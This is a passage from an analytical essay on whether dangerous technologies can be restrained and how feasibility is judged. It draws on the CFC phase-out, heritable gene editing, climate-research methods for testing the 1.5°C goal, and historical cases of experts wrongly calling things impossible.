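Countries gave up CFCs because of their dangers, even though the chemicals were cheap, useful and profitable, so this is a real case of restraint. But substitutes kept the sacrifice small, and DuPont could expect to make money from selling them. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had happened to base their products on bromine, an ozone hole might have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

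Campaigners seem to have helped, but it is hard to say how much. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the chance of the national CFC bans of the late 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points, and of the stricter international rules after 1990 by 1 to 10 points. These estimates are little more than educated guesses, based on a few hours of research into each case.

Some producers cheated. Scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had begun to rise after 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the discovery became public, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The violation lasted several years, but outsiders could detect it without entering a factory.

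### Gene-edited babies

The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalls that in December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human genome editing declared it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing on patients. Just before the second summit opened, He Jiankui announced the first births of children whose genomes had been edited. He had edited twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born in 2019. A Chinese court then sentenced him to three years in prison for what KQED describes as the illegal practice of medicine.

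He Jiankui's experiment is still the only publicly known case of embryo editing that led to births, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for deaf couples, but the Russian health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead. Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty discussed in the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The US Congress bars the medicines regulator from reviewing trials that involve edited embryos, so nobody can get permission for one.

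Companies are now putting more pressure on this restraint. Undark (2026) reports that three start-ups were considering embryo editing in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics. Another, Preventive, has looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui was out of prison and vowing to resume his work.

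The science is advancing too. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) describes experiments in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called that October for international standards with credible oversight.

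It is hard to tell how much of the delay so far is due to restraint. ISCT, which joined the call for a ten-year pause, rejects claims that the technology is ready, because nobody has shown that it works without harmful side effects. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can also avoid doing so by having doctors test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) reports remarkable progress in treating some genetic diseases after birth, by editing cells that patients do not pass on to their children.

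Few people have therefore had much reason to break the rules so far. He Jiankui's punishment and Rebrikov's retreat suggest that the rules have some effect. The result to date is a delay of about eight years in any wider use, and nobody knows whether it would last if a safe and profitable technique became available.

### What a list of cases can prove

The Montreal Protocol is a genuine success, and one is enough to refute the claim that people never give up a valuable technology. But we can't infer from it, or from Ostrom's villages, how often attempts at restraint succeed, because we would also have to count the failures. Suppose all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine successes. The success rate would be 80% if people had made 200 attempts, but 1% if they had made 16,000. Nobody has a reliable count of attempts, and it isn't obvious what to include. A government that spends ten years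 negotiating a treaty has clearly made an attempt, but a petition with fifty signatures is a less clear case.

Maas thinks restraint is more common than people realize. People remember the dangerous weapons that armies built and the treaties that collapsed, while technologies that nobody built are mostly forgotten. People can also easily assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* argued similarly that people mostly remember the long protest campaigns that failed, because campaigns that win quickly are short and their targets look doomed in hindsight.

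Anyone who sets out to collect examples of restraint will find more of them than a random search would. AI Impacts looks for cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and then investigates the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often it happens. To learn that, it would be better to choose technologies without knowing what became of them, for example by following up every new weapon in a country's military plans for 1950. Maas's list of nuclear programmes comes closest, because it includes countries that built the bomb as well as countries that stopped, but it covers only one technology, which is unusually expensive.

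Secrecy makes some cases look better than they are. A list compiled in 1985 could easily have wrongly included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. Some of today's supposed successes may also turn out to be failures, especially where cheating is easy to hide. Suspicion can be wrong too. In 2003 the American and British governments were convinced that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, but Iraq had destroyed its stocks years before.

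Another objection is that people sometimes abandon a technology because it isn't very good. Maas lists the electric car, which was popular in the United States in the early 1900s, and attributes its decline to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. In a comment on Maas's essay, Gietelink Oldenziel finds this explanation very hard to believe and suggests that batteries couldn't compete with petrol until recently. The average energy that a battery of a given size could store rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020.

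Electric cars' feminine image came partly from their engineering, since they made shorter trips and needed no hand crank to start. Even so, Gietelink Oldenziel has the better argument, because a car with a small fraction of its rival's range would have struggled whatever its image. Danger was not why drivers rejected electric cars, so their decline isn't an example of restraint even if Maas is right.

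Other entries on Maas's list can also be explained by reasons besides danger. In 1963 the United States put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but it dropped the idea after communications satellites made it unnecessary. Nuclear-powered aircraft raised fears of radioactive crashes, but they also needed very heavy shielding, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas acknowledges that decision-makers sometimes thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and finds only "a few" cases in which they seem to have held back out of genuine concern about risks, treaties, their country's standing or public pressure. The figure of 160 is therefore a poor guide to how often people have given up something valuable because it was dangerous.

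The objection can also go too far, because a technology may be poor as a result of restraint. Korzekwa describes how the cost of building nuclear power stations fell as countries built more of them, until regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction around 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build stations cheaply. Someone who says that nuclear power failed because it was expensive may therefore be describing an effect of restraint. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that could show whether it is.

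Heninger says that most of the historical evidence of restraint comes from pauses of about 50 years, and that there is much less for a pause of 1,000 years. Even a long pause can end suddenly. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering research for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

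### Conditions that recur

A few conditions recur when restraint succeeds, and some of them are usually missing when it fails. The table compares the five cases on four such conditions, using rough judgements.

| Case | Few able to make it | Acceptable alternative | Outsiders can detect cheating | Penalty for refusing or cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | Uncertain | Proposed but never agreed | No restraint |
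| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | An ally's protection, for some | Often | Sanctions, loss of protection | Fewer nuclear powers |
| Biological weapons | No | Nuclear weapons, for some | Rarely | Weak | Fewer open programmes, one huge secret one |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss of trade | Much less harm |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Embryo testing, for most couples | Sometimes | Prison in some countries | Very few births so far |

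The two clearest successes, phasing out CFCs and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, met all four conditions at least in part. Having an alternative to a technology is evidently not enough without the other conditions, since the Soviet Union built biological weapons despite its huge nuclear arsenal. It is also not enough that few can make the technology. In 1946 only the United States could make an atomic bomb, but other countries had no reason to accept a lasting American monopoly.

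Maas notes other conditions in cases where a country or company held back on its own. The technology would take many years to develop, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. A single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

Korzekwa stresses the role of social norms, especially when regulators back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would lose its reputation as well as its licence. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for forbidding something that would have gone well. Disasters strengthen this caution for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident of 2011, and opponents of infecting volunteers cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left hundreds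 of Black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years.

Heninger argues that it is much easier to stop people from inventing a technology than to stop an existing one from spreading, because others can copy a design that works. The Soviet Union, for example, copied the American design for its first atomic bomb. Acting early probably helps, but it is not always necessary, since governments acted against CFCs more than fifty years after chemists developed them, when factories all over the world were using them.

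We should be careful with these generalisations. Even if each of the four conditions in the table could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The two clearest successes also had other things in common, such as strong support from the United States, so we can't tell which condition made the difference. Two of the five cases also concern the same weapon, so they are not fully independent.

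## How have climate researchers tested whether a goal is feasible?

Five cases of restraint are too few to show which conditions make it succeed. Climate researchers have much more data, because countries have recorded their energy use for decades, and they have a numerical goal to test. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C, and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, compared with temperatures before industrialisation. Researchers then had to determine whether 1.5°C was merely expensive or already impossible. The answer affects practical decisions, since a city that expects 1.5°C of warming may build lower sea walls than one that expects 2.5°C.

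The latest reports of the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, mention feasibility more than 500 times. But researchers have no agreed way to define or assess it, as Jewell and Cherp (2023) point out in *The feasibility of climate action*. The paper proposes calling an action feasible if it is "do-able under realistic assumptions".

### Anna and the lake

To separate feasibility from ideas that people confuse with it, Jewell and Cherp imagine a woman called Anna beside a lake:

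- It is *plausible* that Anna crosses if she gets a boat and learns to sail. The story is consistent, but nobody has shown that she can get a boat.
- It is *feasible* for her to cross because she has a boat and is learning to sail.
- She will *probably* cross soon because she has a boat she can sail and needs something on the other shore.

"Possible" is wider than all of these, because it also covers outcomes that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. For example, Anna might cross in a vehicle that someone invents next year.

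A feasible crossing becomes probable when Anna has a reason to make it. The pesticide ban was also feasible for the coalition but very unlikely. Climate researchers argue more about the line between plausible and feasible, which depends on evidence. A scenario in which thousands of machines remove carbon dioxide from the air is plausible if the calculations are sound. To show that it is feasible, someone has to find out who would pay for the machines, who could build them in time and whether people would accept them.

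### Causes, comparisons and control

Jewell and Cherp think a good feasibility assessment must explain causes, make comparisons and consider what its readers control. Explaining causes means tracing the events that would bring an outcome about or block it. In the 1980s, José Goldemberg and colleagues argued that developing countries would do better to use energy efficiently than to build enough power stations for wasteful equipment. Their argument rested on claims that a critic could check separately: efficient equipment could provide the same services with a fraction of the energy, rich countries already used it, and some had spread to Brazil.

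Almost every policy meets some resistance, so saying that a carbon tax would meet resistance isn't very informative without a comparison. In 2014 Jesse Jenkins estimated the highest price on carbon dioxide that American businesses and households would tolerate. He compared it with the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne, which many economists recommend as the price to charge. According to Jewell and Cherp, the highest tolerable price was about two orders of magnitude lower. If a tonne did $100 of damage, for example, Americans would accept a price of about $1.

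Jenkins concluded that the economically ideal carbon price was politically infeasible in the United States, and that the country therefore needed other policies too. He did not rule out cutting emissions. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy without a carbon tax, although it repealed many of them in 2025. Subsidies evidently have political limits too, but someone who rules out deep emissions cuts because voters hate carbon taxes is rejecting the goal because of problems with one policy.

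Jenkins treated the resistance of businesses and households as fixed but assumed that policymakers could choose freely, because he was advising policymakers. Jewell and Cherp defend this approach. An assessment that treats its readers' choices as fixed can lead them to give up on something they could do. One that overstates their control is also misleading, since a minister can offer a subsidy for wind farms but can't make investors accept it. Jenkins's approach is close to Lawford-Smith's rule of leaving out the agent's own motivation but counting everyone else's.

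### The inside view and the outside view

Researchers usually explore climate goals with large computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate. They choose a limit on warming and look for a consistent set of changes that would meet it. They can produce thousands of scenarios by varying their assumptions, and the IPCC's database holds more than 1,200.

A path that works in a model may not be feasible in practice, because models represent costs and physical limits fairly well but usually leave out public opposition, resistance from coal companies and the priorities of governments. In a well-known scenario from 2018, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues limited warming to 1.5°C without removing carbon dioxide except by planting trees. They assumed that the whole world would rapidly adopt the most efficient ways of using energy. Critics replied that efficiency makes heating and travel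 cheaper, so people use more of both, which cancels out some of the energy saved.

Some researchers have responded by considering more kinds of obstacles. Teams of IPCC authors score each option for economic, technological, social, institutional, geophysical and ecological barriers, often using traffic-light colours. Jewell and Cherp doubt that the scores are comparable. One assessment found that public acceptance was a barrier for electric vehicles but not for solar power, though the studies it drew on had probably measured acceptance in different ways. A longer list of obstacles may also make people overconfident, because a detailed story feels more realistic.

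Modellers who work closely with the governments that chose a goal may also find it awkward to call that goal infeasible. Jewell and Cherp describe critics' complaint that politicians set a target, researchers construct scenarios that reach it, and people then cite the scenarios as proof that the target is feasible. Many of these scenarios relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and including this removal made it seem feasible. It is wishful thinking to assume that removal on this scale is possible because the target requires it.

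In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the inside view, in which people judge a plan from its own details, from the outside view, in which they judge it from the record of similar cases. The students who underestimated how long their theses would take were using the inside view. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that if people apply both views with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate.

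The outside view requires reference cases, which are past cases similar enough in their causes to serve as evidence about a proposed action. A researcher who insists on close similarity may find only two or three cases, but if she accepts loose similarity, critics will call them irrelevant. One team studying a plan to expand hydrogen production in Europe used cases as varied as nuclear weapons, smartphones and high-speed railways.

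### A worked example: giving up coal in Asia

Jewell and Cherp combine the two views in what they call a feasibility space, a chart that shows past cases and a proposed action together. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, built one to find out whether countries had ever given up fossil fuels as fast as the 1.5°C goal would require. The method has five steps:

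1. Define the action, including its scale, place and date. Vinichenko and colleagues took the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios and worked out how quickly each region would have to stop burning coal and gas for electricity.
2. Find reference cases. They searched the records of 105 countries and several world regions from 1960 to 2018. Counting recent pledges to give up coal, they found 147 cases in which a fuel lost more than 5% of the electricity supply within ten years. They then concentrated on the 43 cases in larger electricity systems.
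3. Measure every case in the same way. They divided the fall in generation from a fuel by the total electricity supply. If a country supplies 300 units of electricity a year and generates 90 fewer from coal than it did a decade earlier, its rate of decline is 30%.
4. Chart the cases along with the circumstances that affected them. These were the size of the electricity system, the growth in demand and whatever replaced the fuel. They divided the chart into zones with many precedents, few precedents and none, and a separate zone for the collapse of the Soviet economy.
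5. Place the proposed action on the chart, then consider what is unusual about it. This last step brings back the inside view.

The size of the electricity system mattered a great deal. Fuels declined by more than 30% in only 11 cases, and ten of those were in countries with very small systems, such as Denmark. In systems as large as the regions in the scenarios, the rate was rarely above 10%, although the rate for American coal was 19% between 2008 and 2018. Vinichenko and colleagues explain that a large system contains more kinds of power station and more political interests, so the same pressure is less likely to affect all of them at once.

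The hardest test was coal in Asia. In scenarios that exceed 1.5°C slightly or not at all, coal there had to decline by a median of 31% between 2020 and 2030. The closest precedent was the recent decline of coal in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that uses about as much electricity. But the circumstances were very different:

| | OECD, 2008–2018 | Asia, 2020–2030, in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
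| Decline of coal, as a share of electricity supply | 11% | 31% |
| Growth in demand for electricity | 1% | 27% |
| Average age of coal power stations at the start | 31 years | 12 years |

Of the 35 such scenarios for Asia, 23 required a decline with no precedent and six required a decline with few precedents. The remaining six looked easier, but they assumed that the whole world would introduce a carbon tax in 2020, which did not happen, and they needed a rarely seen decline in the following decade.

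The chart showed a more hopeful result for coal in the OECD, where almost half of the 69 scenarios had many precedents and only two had none. Vinichenko and colleagues thought these countries might go faster, since their power stations were old and Britain had already achieved 30% in a decade. An ambitious plan can therefore look feasible by this method, which also helps to identify where a plan departs furthest from experience.

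### When the past is a poor guide

Critics of the outside view say that the future will differ from the past, and solar power is their best example. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from climate and energy models. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall in cost and the actual rate to about 80%.

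That was mainly a failure of modelling. The price of solar panels had fallen by about a fifth with every doubling of production for decades, so extending that trend would have given better forecasts. But researchers who used reference cases also underestimated solar power. In 2021 Cherp and colleagues studied its growth in 60 countries. Where growth had stabilised, solar generation had typically added at most 0.6% of the country's electricity supply a year. Half of the 1.5°C scenarios needed more than 1.4% a year worldwide. That seemed very hard, especially as countries that started later had not reached higher rates. Yet in 2024 solar power added about 1.5% of the world's electricity supply, according to the energy research group Ember.

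Jewell and Cherp answer the general objection by pointing out that the forces people expect to speed up change also shaped past changes. These forces include government policies, falling costs and the spread of technology to poorer countries, and vested interests and weak institutions held past changes back despite them. Anyone who expects a different result therefore has to explain why the balance of these forces will change. That is a reasonable demand, and solar power could meet it because its costs had long been falling fast.

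Cheap solar power does not by itself close coal power stations. New sources of energy have often added to old ones instead of replacing them. Solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, according to a UN Environment Programme statement reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). But the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) pointed out that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025, so the pessimists were largely right about how hard it would be to stop burning coal.

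Another problem with using precedents to judge what is feasible is that what people did depended on how hard they tried. Many of the fastest declines that Vinichenko and colleagues found came after the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments feared losing their fuel supplies. In 1973 a French official would have found few precedents, if any, for replacing oil with nuclear power as fast as France soon did. A precedent is strong evidence that something similar is feasible, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it isn't, especially if nobody has tried. Vinichenko and colleagues concluded only that limiting warming to 1.5°C would be difficult without ways of phasing out fossil fuels that go far beyond past experience.

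### When 1.5°C moved out of reach

When the IPCC published its 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, Jim Skea, one of its leaders, said the goal was "possible within the laws of chemistry and physics" but would need unprecedented changes. Two years later, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp asked whether it was also politically feasible. They judged that the necessary actions cost more than the people and institutions concerned could bear. They thought costs might fall and institutions might grow stronger, but probably not in time to meet the goal.

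UNEP later began to describe exceeding 1.5°C as unavoidable. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) concluded that warming will pass that limit, very likely within ten years. The lead author, Anne Olhoff, said that deep cuts could delay this, "but we can no longer totally avoid it", Dawn reported. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* describes UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September 2026, as the first report in which UNEP called staying below the limit impossible, not just unlikely, although the 2025 report had come very close. The October 2026 Emissions Gap Report called exceeding the limit "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

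Long-term warming stands at about 1.4°C (Carrier Management, 2026), so the world has not yet passed the 1.5°C limit. The judgement that it will do so depends on how much more carbon dioxide people can emit first. In their 2025 annual update of the main measures of climate change, Piers Forster and colleagues estimated that people could emit another 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, that allowance would last just over three years, and more than half of it will be gone by the end of 2026. If emissions had instead fallen in a straight line from the start of 2025, they would have averaged 20 billion tonnes a year and had to reach zero in 6.5 years to stay within the allowance. They would have had to fall by about 6 billion tonnes every year, roughly three times as much as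 in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy.

In 2018 the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Emissions were 42 billion tonnes a year, so cutting them by about 1.5 billion tonnes each year would have kept the total within that limit and reached zero in almost 28 years. People have since emitted more than 300 billion tonnes, and scientists have also revised their estimates. The goal became infeasible gradually, as each year of high emissions made the required yearly cuts larger, until no government or group of governments had a realistic way to make them in time.

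It is physically possible to close every coal power station and ground every aircraft within a few years. The goal is still out of reach because people could not replace the energy they need for food, heating and transport that quickly, even if most governments wanted to. These soft constraints have combined into something close to a hard one, as Wiens warned they could.

Jewell and Cherp's 2020 forecast has come true, but this doesn't prove that the goal was already infeasible in 2020. Governments never came close to making the best available attempt, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. UNEP blames decades of insufficient action, which implies that people could once have done better.

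UNEP still keeps the 1.5°C goal, but meeting it now means exceeding the limit by as little as possible and returning to it by 2100. In the best scenario in the October report, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of being back at 1.5°C by the end of the century. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to achieve this, but countries' current pledges would cut them by only 11–15%. Returning to 1.5°C would not undo all the harm, because some changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, are irreversible.

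It is doubtful whether even this revised goal is feasible. Rogelj says that the new scenario stays within limits of feasibility and sustainability, so it takes more than physics into account. But returning to 1.5°C means removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and Eos reports that only 12 projects to capture carbon from the air and store it underground have succeeded so far. In Jewell and Cherp's terms, the return looks plausible, but the means to achieve it are still very limited.

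The research institute Climate Analytics objected that UNEP's September report risked being a call to apathy and barely addressed phasing out fossil fuels (*UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026)). The worry is reasonable, because people can easily hear "we will exceed 1.5°C" as "we can't stop climate change", but hiding the news would leave sea-wall planners working from the wrong warming figure. In an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* (2026), Jewell says that change can feasibly happen fast enough for 2°C, but not for 1.5°C. Giving up coal quickly enough for 2°C would require compensating the people and companies who lose by it, which some countries have already spent billions doing. Under current policies, warming would reach about 2.6°C or 2.8°C according to projections in UNEP's two 2026 reports, so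 governments can still prevent a great deal of harm after missing 1.5°C.

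## What evidence would show that a risk cannot be averted?

UNEP could call it impossible to stay below 1.5°C because scientists had estimated how much more carbon dioxide people could emit, and simple arithmetic showed how soon they would emit it. Claims about technological risks seldom have such solid support. Someone who says that nobody can stop a technology may be relying on a law of nature, a list of methods that won't work, past failures, the lack of any past success, or an expert's word. This table ranks these kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest:

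| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A law of nature or mathematical proof | Nobody can ever do it | Whether something slightly different is possible |
| A list of every known route, with an obstacle on each | Nobody now knows how to do it | Routes nobody has thought of |
| Serious attempts that failed | Similar attempts seldom succeed | Better or different attempts |
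| No precedent | Nobody has done it yet | Whether anyone has tried |
| Expert opinion | Whatever the expert's reasons establish | Whether the expert considered the right routes |

The order is only a rough guide, because sixty serious attempts that failed are better evidence than a hastily made list of routes.

### "No known route" and "no route"

A proof is conclusive, but it often rules out less than people think. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every computer virus without making a mistake. His theorem doesn't show that computers can't be protected from viruses, because antivirus programs still catch most of them without being perfect.

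An argument that appears to rest on a law of nature may actually depend on an incomplete list of known possibilities. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke imagined describing the atomic bomb to a scientist of about 1890. The scientist would have answered that energy can't come from nowhere, so it must come from a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring or some other known source. He would have been right about the law, but his list of sources left out the nucleus of the atom.

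Clarke's best example of an incomplete list comes from the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Nobody could fetch a piece of a star, and Comte knew of no other way to find out. Scientists later invented the spectroscope, which splits starlight into its colours and so reveals the star's chemical elements. Comte had good grounds for saying that nobody knew how to do it, but not for saying that nobody ever would.

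Planners can often sensibly ignore the difference between "very hard" and "impossible", because a government can't build next year's budget around a discovery that nobody has made. Jewell and Cherp treat a climate policy as infeasible if no known chain of causes leads to it, but they accept that the known chains change as people learn more. People should reconsider a judgment of infeasibility when they learn something relevant.

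A list of methods is more convincing if its headings cover every possibility. For example, a country that wants fuel for a nuclear weapon has to make it, get it from a willing supplier, or steal it, so a government that blocked all three would have blocked every route. But "make it" includes methods that engineers haven't invented yet, so a complete set of headings doesn't guarantee a complete list of methods. This is equally a problem for people who think they have blocked every route to a weapon and people who think they have ruled out every way of stopping one.

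### Counting failures

If people have tried something several times and always failed, we can estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

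1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher than this, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing n failures in a row.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives a single best estimate instead of an upper bound. If every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before anyone tried, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2).

| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule |
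|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 60 | 5% | 1.6% |

If five out of five attempts at a kind of treaty have failed, the success rate could still be almost one in two. It takes about 60 failures without a success to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate down to 5%. No number of failures brings the bound to zero, and few kinds of treaty have been seriously attempted even 60 times.

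The first row applies to proposals that nobody has tried. If no country has made a serious attempt to give up a certain kind of weapon, n is zero, and the fact that none has given it up is no evidence about whether an attempt would work. Rejected proposals don't count as attempts. If a parliament votes down a ban twenty times, it shows that it is unwilling to try one, but this doesn't show that a ban would fail. Supporters also can't use Laplace's rule to claim that an untried plan has a 50% chance of success, since that figure comes entirely from the assumption that all success rates were equally likely to begin with.

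Political attempts are also rarely independent. Suppose half of all ministers veto every proposal, and the other half accept any given proposal with a probability of 80%. An official takes ten proposals to the same minister, who rejects them all. If the official treats these as independent attempts, the table gives an upper bound of 26% on the next proposal's chance of success. But the rejections show that this minister almost certainly vetoes everything, so the chance of success with this minister is close to zero, while with a different minister it is still 40%. Ten rejections by ten different ministers would be much stronger evidence that the proposals were hopeless.

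The failed attempts must also be comparable to the one people are considering. If five villages have each failed to stop a dam, that is weak evidence that the national government couldn't stop it. Scalar feasibility depends on the best available attempt, which may be much better than the average one.

Even a low success rate may be enough if people can keep trying, because small chances add up, as they did for the five competing laboratories. Twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Likewise, a ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks grow. People may therefore be too pessimistic about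 repeated attempts and too optimistic about permanent bans.

### Experts who said it couldn't be done

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about progress in splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester. He warned people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine" (*Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation*, 1933). After reading about the speech in a newspaper, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team ran the first such reaction in Chicago (Wattenberg, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, 1993).

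Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the method he was discussing, though people tell this story as a warning against believing experts. According to the physics blog Backreaction (2011), he was talking about reactions set off by beams of protons, which are a hopeless source of power. The nucleus repels protons because both have a positive charge, and even fast particles hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Niels Bohr was also doubtful. These three leading physicists agreed, but only about one route. Neutrons offered another, because they have no charge and the nucleus doesn't repel them.

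Accounts of what Rutherford said differ. In one version, he said only that people couldn't get commercially useful power from the atom with the means and knowledge then available, which was correct. In another, he added that they were unlikely ever to do so, which his evidence about proton beams couldn't support.

Szilard's idea was also much less convincing in 1933 than it seems now. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent and found it mostly wrong. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of uranium that makes a chain reaction possible. Szilard had no evidence that any element would behave as required, and he relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. A sceptic could justifiably have said that Szilard hadn't shown a chain reaction was feasible, but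 not that his errors showed it was impossible.

Experts may also say "impossible" when they mean "unlikely". After the discovery of fission, Szilard persuaded the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi about chain reactions, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility. When pressed again, he put it at 10%, which was far more informative than his first answer. The story appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It.

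Clarke drew a general law from cases like Rutherford's: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, but "very probably wrong" when he says it is impossible. The cases don't support the law, because Clarke collected only the mistakes. As with the lists of successful restraint, a collection of one kind of case can't show how common it is. Scientists have also correctly told thousands of inventors that their perpetual motion machines wouldn't work, but those judgments are rarely written about.

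To measure how often experts are wrong, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, mainly on politics and economics, before the results were known. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not. The 15% error rate is too high to treat "no chance" as proof, but far too low to assume that an expert who says it is "very probably wrong". However, these experts were predicting what people would do, not what people could do if they tried.

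The same review says Tetlock concluded that the experts did little better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They checked some forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other educated forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so this is only tentative evidence that expertise helps more on some subjects than others.

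Clarke's law also overstates how far we can rely on people who say that something is possible. The mathematician Charles Babbage was right that a machine could carry out any calculation step by step, but he spent much of his life and fortune on one that he never finished. Clarke thought that the precision engineering Babbage needed did not yet exist. Babbage was about a century too early. With an error that large, a plan to avert a risk by 2035 would not work until 2135, which would be too late.

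### Constraints that look fixed until they give way

Political obstacles can disappear faster than technical ones, and with less warning. In January 1989 East German leader Erich Honecker said the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. The Wall opened that November. Governments had fallen across much of Eastern Europe by the end of the year, surprising their leaders, their opponents and the foreign experts who studied them.

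In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) proposed a theory of why revolutions surprise people. He argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Because everyone sees only what others say in public, a government that most people detest can look secure. A small increase in the opposition's apparent size, perhaps caused by a trivial event, can then bring the government down.

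For example, suppose ten people dislike their government, but each will protest only if enough others already are. The numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, and nobody joins because the next two each require two protesters. Then one of those two has an argument with a policeman and becomes willing to join a single protester. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. An observer who counted protesters the day before would have found one, and could not have known that a single argument could bring out eight more.

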